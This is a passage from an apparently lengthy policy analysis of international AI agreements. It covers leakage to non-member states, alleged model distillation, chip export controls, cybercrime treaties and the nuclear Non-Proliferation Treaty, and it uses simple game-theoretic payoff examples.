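Members also have reasons to want foreign open-weight models. AISI notes that organisations can run them without sending data to the developer and adapt them to their own needs. This makes it harder to say whose AI a product is. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives false health advice, the local company is the more obvious party to hold liable, and the law has not settled what the American developer owes.

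### Distillation

A developer can catch up faster by distilling a stronger model. It sends the model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to reproduce them. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, in breach of the American companies' terms of use, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

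The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they describe these campaigns as the core of the six companies' development strategy. They add that the copying made training a frontier model much quicker and cheaper for these companies.

The volume of copied text does not show how much the copying mattered. Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1, but a model can learn far more per token from a strong model's worked answers than from ordinary web pages. An Interconnects article on Kimi K3 credited Moonshot AI with scaling up known ingredients such as data, algorithms and architecture, which suggests its engineers did much of the work themselves.

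An AI agreement's prospects depend partly on how much of outsiders' progress comes from distillation. If most of it does, outsiders would also slow down if members stopped releasing stronger models, and they would undermine a cap less than the short lags suggest. If distillation helps only a little, outsiders would continue at nearly the same speed. The US government has an interest in attributing its rivals' success to copying, and the Chinese companies have an interest in denying it, so an agreement's designers would be unwise to rely on either side's claims.

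### Developers, researchers and compute that move abroad

Companies facing strict rules often threaten to leave. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage, in which companies exploit differences between countries' rules, and fragmentation, in which those rules diverge. He thinks this trade-off may push countries with similar interests to harmonise their rules in clubs.

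The largest American developers probably could not carry out a threat to leave the country. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the Californian AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that a company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it. Without the approval of Congress, the president can block chip exports under existing regulations and use a separate emergency powers law to freeze assets and stop transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Smugglers typically get a few thousand chips out at a time, while a frontier company would have to move millions. A company that abandoned its American data centres would still need new chips, and the US government could press manufacturers not to supply them.

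The concentration of compute in the US supports this argument. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone there. No other country could quickly house a large American developer.

But the argument is about the US, which has not joined any agreement that limits frontier AI. Canada or the Netherlands would find it much harder to stop a developer from leaving, because neither has comparable power over chips and banks. Even the US government probably could not stop individuals from leaving with their own money. Redwood Research doubts that what these people knew would be enough to compete with the companies they had left. It also expects a gradual move of staff and data centres to provoke a backlash, though a government might be slow to notice that a company was building its next few data centres elsewhere.

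Leakage can also occur without anyone moving abroad. If a member's developers slow down, investors can fund a competitor that is already abroad, and customers can switch to it within hours.

### Attacks launched from outside

Attackers can use an outsider's AI against members even if those members refuse to buy it. Britain, which signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026, has seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports a National Cyber Security Centre warning that attackers are combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The best-known of these tools, Artex, was reportedly involved in a breach at the European Commission. The FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. In August, Axios described an automated attack on Taiwan's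 government that used open-source AI agents.

The British agency said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, that the tools were noisy and therefore easy to detect, and that ordinary good security would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. It described the danger as one of speed, persistence and low cost.

The warning is also limited as evidence against outsiders. It does not say where the attackers are, and criminals in Britain can download a Chinese model as easily as criminals in Belarus. The illegal resellers may be selling access to closed models from countries that restrain their developers. Bringing every outsider into an agreement would not stop such attacks, although it could stop the supply of new and more capable open models.

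### What leakage does to the ten-state example

In the original example, a state gives up 3.5 by restraining itself, and its restraint is worth 1 to every state. Suppose outsiders undo 40 per cent of what the members achieve. Each member's restraint is then worth 0.6 to every state, and each of k members gets 0.6k − 3.5. Five members would get −0.5 each, so an agreement would need at least six, who would get 0.1 each.

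| | No leakage | 40% leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest group that gains | 4 | 6 |
| Each member gets | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Each outsider gets | 4 | 3.6 |
| All ten together | 26 | 15 |

Six is also the stable size. If one of the six left, the other five would give up restraint, and an outsider that joined would lower its payoff from 3.6 to 0.7. The agreement has more members than before but does less good, so the number of signatures would be a poor measure of its success. It is also fragile. If each member gave up 3.7 through restraint instead of 3.5, the six would lose more than they gained.

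Nobody has measured leakage from an AI agreement, but 40 per cent is a plausible guess. If members held back a model with dangerous hacking abilities for a year, and an outsider published an equally capable one after six or seven months (Barry's estimate of the lag), the restraint would last only about half as long as intended. This assumes that outsiders would progress as fast without the members' models to learn from.

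The calculation leaves out what the host state earns. An outsider that attracts the displaced customers, investment and data centres gains revenue and jobs that it would lose by joining. If these gains were worth 2, the outsider would get 5.6 by staying out and 0.7 by joining.

Leakage can also exceed 100 per cent. If people move from a model with good safeguards to one with almost none, the members' restraint may leave everyone in more danger than before. Where outsiders rely on distilling members' models, restraint by members could slow the outsiders down too, making leakage negative.

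### When one outsider is enough

A single state outside the agreement can cause all the leakage. If nine of the ten states were members and the tenth undid more than about 61 per cent of their restraint, the nine would be better off abandoning the agreement. Whether one state can undo that much depends on how the efforts of different states combine.

*From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, a 1983 paper by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, describes three kinds of public good. Some depend on everyone's total effort, some on the least effort anyone makes, and some on the best single effort. An island's sea wall is of the second kind if each landowner builds the stretch along his own coast, because the water comes in at the lowest point. If nine states each make an effort of 10 and a tenth makes none, the total is 90 out of a possible 100, the least effort is 0 and the best is 10.

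The value of a shared record of AI accidents depends on the total effort of the states contributing to it. Each state's reports add to what developers everywhere can learn. If one state reports nothing, the record loses about what that state would have added, and the other members can carry on without it.

Keeping a dangerous model's weights out of circulation is a weakest-link problem, meaning that everyone's safety depends on the least careful party. If ten states each have a developer with such a model, nine can guard their weights perfectly and still be no safer if the tenth state's developer publishes its own. A state therefore can't free-ride on the others' caution, because that caution is useless without its own. It also has no reason to be more careful than the least careful state, so one reckless outsider can lower the standards of the rest.

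Finding a flaw in widely used software takes only one capable team, which can then publish a repair for the whole world, as the defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview tried to do. A state outside the agreement does no harm by not joining this work. But the repair protects only users who install it, and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows how quickly an attacker might exploit any delay.

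The state outside an agreement that matters most is one with both a capable developer and a government that lets that developer take risks. Most states have no frontier developer and nothing dangerous to publish, however lax their laws are.

### Adding up the risk from several outsiders

Few dangers are pure weakest-link problems, since a careless state may be lucky for years. Suppose that each of n outsiders has a probability p of causing a global disaster in any given year, and that these risks are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of them does so is

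1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For ten outsiders at 1 per cent each, this comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent a year. Over a decade the chance would be about 63 per cent. Each of the ten governments could correctly believe that its own developers were 99 per cent safe this year, even though the combined risk to the world was serious.

The same overall risk can be spread very differently among states. If nine outsiders each carry a risk of 0.1 per cent and one carries 9 per cent, the total is 9.8 per cent. The table's figures are based on the assumption that a state poses no risk once it joins.

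| States still outside | Chance of disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| Ten at 1% each | 9.6% |
| Nine at 1% each, after one has joined | 8.6% |
| Nine at 0.1% and one at 9% | 9.8% |
| The one at 9%, after the other nine have joined | 9.0% |
| Nine at 0.1%, after the one at 9% has joined | 0.9% |

When states pose equal risks, each new member helps by about the same amount. But if one state accounts for most of the risk, bringing it in lowers the risk by nearly nine percentage points, while bringing in all the others lowers it by less than one. Diplomats who had to choose would do better to focus on that state, even if it wanted large concessions.

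Leakage could make the wrong choice of members harmful. If the nine safer states joined and some of their developers' work moved to the risky state, raising its risk from 9 to 10 per cent, the world would be slightly worse off than with no agreement.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The assumption that the outsiders' failures are independent is also doubtful, because shared open-weight models and common training methods make some correlation likely. If all ten outsiders relied on the same flawed safety test, they might all fail or none fail, and the chance of at least one disaster could be as low as 1 per cent.

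### Interdependent security

Outsiders' carelessness can also make precautions less worthwhile for members. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied this problem in a 2003 paper, *Interdependent Security*, using airline baggage as a main example. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose an aircraft to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. Investigators concluded that Pan Am lost an aircraft this way over Lockerbie in 1988. Screening is worth less to an airline if a bomb in another airline's bag could destroy the aircraft anyway.

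The same reasoning can be put in terms of states. Suppose each of ten states faces a 10 per cent chance that its own developers will cause a disaster that costs it 100. Strict rules would remove this risk and cost 7. Each state without strict rules also has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that hits a given neighbour, and a country can suffer such a loss only once. If m of the other nine states have no strict rules, then adopting them is worth

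0.10 × 100 × 0.95ᵐ.

If all the other states are careful, m is 0 and strict rules are worth 10, so the state adopts them. If none of them is careful, m is 9 and the rules are worth only 6.3, so it doesn't. Both situations are stable, as in an assurance game.

The theory is interesting for AI agreements because a few states can tip the rest from one situation into the other. If three states adopt strict rules, each of the remaining seven has six careless neighbours. Strict rules are then worth 7.35 to it, which is more than they cost, so it adopts them too. Two states would not be enough, because the rules would then be worth only 6.98 to each of the others, less than they cost. The members' restraint therefore makes outsiders want to copy them, while in the free-riding model it gives outsiders no reason to join.

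The theory fits states less well than airlines. It assumes that a party gains from carelessness only by saving money, but a state that skips safety rules may also gain a lead over its rivals, which could easily be worth more than caution's advantage of 0.35 in the example. It also assumes that a party can suffer the loss only once. That is reasonable for the destruction of an aircraft or the collapse of a state, but a country can suffer cyberattacks every week, and preventing one remains worthwhile however many others get through. Finally, an airline can refuse bags from a carrier it doesn't trust. A state can likewise refuse an outsider's online services, but it has no similar defence against published weights or an engineered virus.

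### The unilateralist's curse

A well-intentioned state can also undo the others' restraint. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when several parties share a goal, each can take some action alone, and each judges separately whether the action would do more good than harm. The action goes ahead if any one of them thinks it should, so the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about it.

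Suppose ten well-meaning governments each control a model whose release would be harmful, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistakenly concluding that publishing the weights is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. With twenty governments, it is about 88 per cent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that each party give some weight to what the others have concluded, and sometimes hold back even when its own judgement favours acting. Voting is one way to do this. If the ten governments published only when at least six of them thought it safe, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 1 in 7,000, provided their errors were independent. Voting would help much less if the governments relied on the same laboratory's tests, because they would tend to make the same mistake.

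The unilateralist's curse explains some behaviour by outsiders better than free-riding does. Developers who publish open-weight models often believe they are doing good by spreading a useful technology and reducing the power of a few large companies. An outsider that shared the members' aims but interpreted the evidence differently might agree to submit its decisions to a joint review.

The argument is much less useful when states want different things. A government that publishes a model to win customers or weaken a rival has not misjudged its own interests, and learning that nine others disagree would not change its mind. The curse is most dangerous when an action is quick and irreversible, such as publishing weights. A large training run takes months and a great deal of compute, so other states may notice it in time to object. A vote restrains only states that accept the result, which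 is a lot to expect of a state that had no vote.

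## Why exclusion can weaken a state's reason to comply

A free rider stays outside an agreement by choice, while an excluded state may never have had one. An excluded state can't strictly comply with an AI agreement, because it has no obligations to keep. But it can still behave as the rules require, for example by testing its models before release, and members are safer if it does. People who want rivals and poorer countries inside AI agreements often argue that exclusion makes this less likely. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

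1. Restraint is costly. A state that holds back its AI developers gives up revenue, speed and perhaps military advantage.
2. An excluded state gets none of the benefits that members reserve for one another, however carefully it behaves.
3. It had no say in the rules, so they may suit it badly and its government has no stake in their success.
4. Members cannot fully deny it the capability to build dangerous AI.
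5. It therefore has little reason to restrain itself, and members bear part of the result.

Restraint is costly when it means a cap on frontier training, but much less so when it means testing.

In the ten-state example, a state that restrains its developers ends up 2.5 worse off, whatever the others do. Suppose members also share something they can withhold from others, such as chips or early warnings of attacks, and that it is worth b to each of them. A state that is free to join will do so if b is more than 2.5. An excluded state loses 2.5 by restraining its developers however large b is, because restraint doesn't earn it the benefit. Members also can't threaten to withdraw the benefit, since the excluded state never had it.

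If members have nothing to withhold, exclusion does not change a state's reason to comply, because an excluded state is in the same position as a free rider. Members can also offer the benefits to non-members, for instance by selling chips to any state that accepts inspections, even if it has no vote.

Governments can exclude a state from writing the rules, from membership or from the technology, and a state can face one kind of exclusion without the others. India had no part in writing the main cybercrime treaty but could have applied to join it. China attended Britain's AI summit in 2023 while American rules stopped it from buying the best chips. Poland, a NATO ally, learned in January 2025 that the US would limit how many of those chips it could import.

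### The 118 absent countries

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence looked at seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, from the OECD's 2019 AI principles to a 2024 ministerial declaration in Seoul. It found that 118 countries were party to none of them and seven were party to all.

| UN regional group | Countries | Party to none of the seven |
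|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The regional pattern is stark, but the number of countries party to all seven initiatives is less significant than it seems. One initiative was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, so no other country could have been party to all seven. The count also leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two UN General Assembly resolutions. Since the count was made, the UN has given every member state a place in its Global Dialogue, and 29 countries have signed up to China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

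The advisory body argued that AI rules must be global to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. It predicted that, as the technology spreads, people would see that no group of states could control it. The count of 118 absent countries is good evidence that a few rich countries wrote the early rules. But the 118 don't include China, which signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and most of them have no developer near the frontier, so the count does little to show that they endanger anyone.

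### Two cybercrime treaties

Cybercrime offers a longer record of how large states respond to rules they didn't write. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, which opened for signature in 2001, requires its parties to outlaw acts such as breaking into computers, give their police powers to secure electronic evidence, and help one another's investigators. The Council's members negotiated it with Canada, Japan, South Africa and the US. Any other state that wants to join must pass a review of its laws and get the unanimous consent of the existing parties (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, *From Budapest to Hanoi*, 2025). The convention had 78 parties by January 2025, but China, India and Russia had not joined.

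India complained repeatedly that it had not helped to draft the Budapest Convention. Its national cyber security coordinator, Gulshan Rai, said of the founding members that "they will make the law and they will change the law", according to The Weekend Leader's *India can't be guest member of EU Budapest Convention*. Seger (2016), in *India and the Budapest Convention*, replied that states that joined late could still help negotiate later additions. As executive secretary of the convention's committee, Seger had an interest in recruiting India, but he also pointed out that India had joined a tax treaty in 2012 that it had not negotiated.

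In another paper, *India and the Budapest Convention*, Kovacs concludes from the tax treaty that India's complaint about the convention's drafting was really an objection to its contents. The convention doesn't list terrorism, one of India's most pressing concerns, among its offences, and it gives parties wide grounds for refusing to help one another. On this view, India's absence from the negotiations mattered because it produced a treaty that neglected Indian priorities. A state with the same priorities might have objected just as much if it had taken part in the negotiations and failed to get its way.

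Having a say in the convention was neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to accept its rules. Russia had a place in the negotiations as a member of the Council of Europe, but never signed. Kovacs reports that it objected mainly to a clause that lets investigators obtain data stored abroad without the other country's permission if a person with lawful authority to disclose the data consents. South Africa helped to negotiate the convention and signed it, but later decided against ratifying, partly out of concern for its sovereignty. Brazil and Nigeria joined without having helped to write it.

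The narrow authorship helped Russia find support for a rival treaty. Russia circulated a draft UN convention in 2017, and in 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to negotiate one, despite American and European opposition. India voted in favour, according to EU Cyber Direct. The Western states that had opposed the talks then took part in them.

Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime* credits a coalition of democratic countries with largely determining the outcome of the negotiations. Russia, China, Iran and India wanted a long list of additional offences, including some kinds of speech, but didn't get it. In the final session, Iran forced seven votes to try to remove human rights safeguards, and only about twenty countries supported it each time. The finished convention borrows heavily from the Budapest Convention.

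Seventy-one states and the European Union signed the UN Cybercrime Convention in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025, according to the United Nations. Russia and China signed on the first day. India had voted for the negotiations and taken part in them but did not sign at the ceremony, which is further evidence that a say in the rules doesn't guarantee acceptance. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reported 96 signatories as of 4 December 2026, not including the US. Only three had ratified the convention, which needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

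States that write rules with rivals may also have to defend those rules indefinitely. Several governments already want to add a protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). China has proposed making it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder and the criminal use of AI, with a catch-all for other harmful acts committed through computer systems. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint, and critics of the convention fear that governments will use such offences against dissidents.

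Writing the first draft doesn't make a state a reliable enforcer either. Just Security calls Russia the largest single source of cybercrime and a safe harbour for ransomware gangs, which lock up victims' data and demand payment. The new convention isn't yet in force, so nobody can say whether Russia will comply with it.

India's response to the Budapest Convention is some evidence against the argument that exclusion weakens a state's reason to comply. India refused to join the treaty, but in 2008 it amended its information technology law, which brought it broadly into line with the convention. It had good reasons to do so, because its own police and courts needed the new laws. A rule on testing AI models might spread in the same way, but a cap on frontier training probably wouldn't.

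India also seems to have missed fairly little by staying out. In 2015, according to Seger's figures, six large American internet companies supplied data in response to 48 per cent of India's requests, compared with an average of 60 per cent for the convention's parties other than the US. The companies responded voluntarily, so membership may not explain the difference.

### China at Bletchley

Britain at first suggested that only like-minded governments would attend its November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, but in September it invited China. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, said that Britain could not protect its people from AI's dangers "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech", according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power.

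Cleverly's case for including China depends on China's capability, since a dangerous Chinese model could harm people in Britain whatever China's intentions. But this doesn't show that having a Chinese delegation at a summit makes such a model less likely, and his opponents attacked his case on that point.

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw China's invitation to the AI summit and wanted Britain to work with its allies instead. HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* quotes her letter as saying that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" there.

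Air Street Press, a technology investment firm's blog, made the fullest case against the invitation. It accused China of breaking promises to open its markets that it had made on joining the World Trade Organization in 2001. It also said China had tried to move internet standard-setting into a UN agency where only governments can negotiate, and to obstruct that agency's study groups until they accepted Chinese proposals. It argued that democracies had not yet agreed among themselves on what they wanted to govern, and should do so before bringing in a determined adversary. It conceded that democracies had blocked many of China's efforts when they organised to oppose them, which somewhat weakens the case for keeping China out.

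The summit ended in a compromise. The analyst Paul Triolo recounts in The Wire China that China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. Its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, but the hosts left him out of a later meeting of like-minded governments. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and several other Western companies backed an agreement to let governments test their models, but Alibaba and Tencent, the Chinese companies present, did not.

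China accepted the general statement, while its companies avoided the commitment that might have restrained them. Truss could take this as confirmation of her view, but China was only partly included. The summit invitation was unlikely to offset its exclusion from the technology, since the US had tightened its controls on chip exports two weeks earlier. Triolo thought those controls made Beijing much less likely to let its companies participate fully. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) notes that Xi Jinping launched China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed technological barriers, the day after the US announced the controls.

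Later evidence is also mixed. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including one from China, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds, according to a British parliamentary debate reproduced by Streetguide. The Chinese signatory was Zhipu AI, which later developed GLM-5.3, the open-weight model with strong hacking abilities. Each company was to set its own thresholds, so releasing the weights may not have broken Zhipu's promise, but the promise evidently did not prevent the release.

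### How much dilution is worth accepting

A rival that joins may insist on weaker rules. Suppose that nine of the ten states have an agreement under which each restrains its developers fully. Each gets 9 − 3.5, or 5.5. The tenth state, attracted by benefits reserved for members, offers to join if everyone adopts a weaker rule, with a fraction s of the original restraint and of its cost. Each of the ten would then get

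s × (10 − 3.5) = 6.5s.

Leaving aside the reserved benefits, the nine gain by accepting only if s is above about 0.85, so they should refuse all but a slight weakening. But if the tenth state undoes 40 per cent of what the nine achieve while it is outside, they get only 0.6 × 9 − 3.5, or 1.9 each, and they gain by accepting any s above about 0.29, including rules at half strength.

Much of the dispute over China is about the size of these two quantities. People who fear leakage from Chinese models will accept much weaker rules to bring China in, while those who think that allies can keep well ahead would rather keep the rules strict. The calculation assumes that the tenth state follows the weaker rules once it has joined. If it cheats, the other nine have relaxed their own restraint without gaining any from the tenth.

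Including a rival may also teach it something. Evaluators who discuss how a model helps design a weapon reveal which methods work, and those who discuss safeguards reveal how to defeat them. Britain's compromise at Bletchley limited this risk by reserving some meetings for allies. Members of an agreement could likewise all receive incident reports while only a few receive details of dangerous capabilities, although those left out would then have some of the same grievances as an excluded state.

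### Three tiers of access to chips

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a set of American export rules that would have divided almost the whole world by access to AI technology. Most of its requirements were to take effect on 15 May. The countries affected had no obligations to accept and no vote on the rules.

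CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes three tiers of countries. The first consisted of 18 close allies and semiconductor producers, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, which could import advanced chips almost freely. The third included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the US would presume against licensing exports of such chips to them. Most countries were in the second tier, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Yemen. So were Poland and the Baltic states, which had strongly supported American security policy.

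Each country in the middle tier could import the equivalent of 49,901 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. Small purchases didn't count towards the limit, and companies could obtain more by meeting strict security requirements and cutting their supply chain ties to China. The administration wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and, according to CSIS, to keep the middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier.

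The numbers show how difficult it is to deny a capability completely. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically achieve about 40 per cent of that in training. A country's full allowance would therefore provide

49,901 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

That allowance would have been enough to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 in three weeks, or to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the framework's threshold for a frontier model, in about two months. A country would have had to put every chip into one project to do this, and the framework separately restricted where companies could train frontier models. The allowance would also have lost value quickly. CSIS estimated that by 2027 it would be equivalent to about 6,400 of the newest chips.

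CSIS expected middle-tier countries to seek promotion to the first tier, but warned that some might drift towards China or jointly build their own modest AI industry. It also noted that the framework gave countries a reason to favour open-weight AI, to which China was the most prolific contributor, because it controlled the export of some trained models but exempted those whose developers had published the weights. If members of an AI agreement tried to limit dangerous models in this way, they could encourage the kind they are least able to control.

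Defenders of the framework replied that few of these countries had ever been serious contenders in AI. CSIS answered that forbidding a country to compete is very different from telling it that it is unlikely to win. The resentment this could cause is hard to measure, but money was also at stake. Malaysia expected its data centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and CSIS judged that it would be hit hardest.

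The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security objected to the burden on American companies, said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status", and promised a replacement. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that earlier controls on chips for China, Russia and some Middle Eastern countries remained.

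Nobody can know how the middle tier would have reacted to several years of these limits. Some of its members have since moved closer to the US. India, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. The US had eased its controls on exports to the Emirates that July, according to a headline from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. This fits the claim that access gives states a reason to cooperate, though these four had other reasons to stay on good terms with the US.

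China has been under American chip controls since October 2022, but its best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed ones. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have been level or ahead, so the small gap doesn't show that the controls failed. It does support the premise that members can slow a capable outsider without stopping it. Exclusion can also make an outsider try harder. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, gives the example of American restrictions on satellite technology in the 1990s. The American share of the market fell from 73 to 25 per cent in a decade, while China developed its own satellites faster.

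### Reasons for restraint that exclusion leaves in place

A government that fears losing control of AI built by its own developers has a reason to restrain them, regardless of who is in an international agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that China's leaders were increasingly wary of catastrophic AI risks. Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to prevent a loss of human control, and a major Communist Party policy document had linked AI safety to national security. Chinese leaders also repeatedly praised the Bletchley summit, so China's inclusion may have helped.

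Fear doesn't always lead to good precautions. Air Street Press cites research on the Chinese government's habit of hiding bad news about disasters, including a four-month cover-up of the SARS outbreak in 2002. A government that hides accidents learns less from them and makes it harder for outsiders to learn from them. An excluded state might therefore want to be careful but take poor precautions, especially if members kept their test methods and incident reports to themselves.

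Commerce can also restrain outsiders. A foreign company that wants European customers has to meet the EU's rules, and CeSIA notes that the company may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to maintain two versions of a product. The excluded state's developers then gain something by following the rules. This motive is weak for a developer that gives its model away, and it doesn't apply to a military laboratory with nothing to sell.

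Most excluded states have no frontier developer to restrain, so the premise about capability matters little for them. Their complaint about having no say in the rules may be fair, but ignoring it would not make members much less safe. The exceptions include countries that host large data centres for others. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia by 2027. If a company from a state under export controls can train models on American chips in such a country, the host's willingness to inspect those data centres matters a good deal, even if the host never builds a frontier model.

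## Rewards for joining

Malaysia would have more reason to let inspectors into its data centres if that earned it something it couldn't get elsewhere, such as a guaranteed supply of advanced chips. This would be a club good, a benefit that members can withhold from everyone else, so a state that wants it has to join.

In the ten-state example, restraint costs a state 3.5 and returns 1 to it, so a state saves 2.5 by staying out. Suppose that every member also receives a benefit worth b, that outsiders get none of it, and that there is no leakage. If all ten states are members, each gets 10 − 3.5 + b, or 6.5 + b. A state that left would lose the benefit but still enjoy the other nine states' restraint, which is worth 9 to it. It stays if

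6.5 + b ≥ 9, so b must be at least 2.5.

With a benefit of 2, each member gets 8.5 and would do better by leaving. With a benefit of 3, it gets 9.5 and stays.

Members could instead pay outsiders to join. Going from four members to ten would raise the payoff of each of the original four from 0.5 to 6.5, a total gain of 24. They could pay each of the six newcomers 2.5, or 15 in all, and still be better off than before. But each of the four would end up with 2.75 while each newcomer got 9, so all four would wish they had waited to be paid too. A club good avoids this problem because the first states to join also receive it.

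States would need very different rewards to join an AI agreement. A country with no frontier developer gives up so little by joining that a modest benefit might be enough. The US and China would give up far more, and they already have most of what it could offer them. Rewards are therefore likely to work best on the states whose restraint matters least, with important exceptions such as countries that host large data centres.

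### The nuclear bargain

The best-known attempt to reward restraint is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). According to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the US and the Soviet Union at first wanted only to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Many other governments objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that some of these governments' countries could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising their draft in the second half of 1967, and the final version promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

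The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the US, Russia, Britain, France and China. The main terms of the bargain, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text on the UN disarmament office's website, are these:

- Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them.
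- Under Articles II and III, all other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting material from peaceful uses.
- Under Article IV, every party has a right to peaceful nuclear energy and to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for it.
- Under Article VI, every party undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming.

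The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. Only four UN members have never accepted it: India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan. South Sudan became independent in 2011, and the other three have nuclear weapons or are thought to have them. doc.surf's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* reports predictions from the 1960s that there would be 25 to 30 nuclear powers within 20 years. There are nine today, although Stafford and Trager cite an estimate that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons.

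Civilian technology doesn't fully explain why states renounced nuclear weapons, since many felt safe without a bomb because a nuclear-armed ally protected them. The historian Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite as a critic of their view, argues that in ratifying the treaty the US did not commit itself to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and notes that it was willing to help some that stayed outside. Article III allows such help as long as the exported material is under IAEA safeguards, so civilian technology was not strictly a club good.

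Access to civilian nuclear technology became more of a reward for joining non-proliferation agreements after 1974, when India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Most of the major suppliers then began to require that recipients join such agreements. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, a political scientist, found that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

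North Korea shows how the bargain can fail. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, when the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying it with power reactors, and never came into compliance. In 1994 the US promised it two reactors and fuel oil if it froze its plutonium programme, but neither reactor was finished. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Article X of the treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The article does not require a departing state to return what it has received, and the knowledge its engineers have gained could hardly be returned anyway.

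Iran may be the next state to leave the treaty. The head of an Iranian parliamentary committee said in November 2026 that several bills to leave were ready and awaiting a decision by the authorities, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). Iran has long cited Article IV to defend its uranium enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. The treaty's review conference in May ended in deadlock over Iran, as Goodman reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026). Regional disputes had also caused the 2015 and 2022 conferences to fail.

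### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

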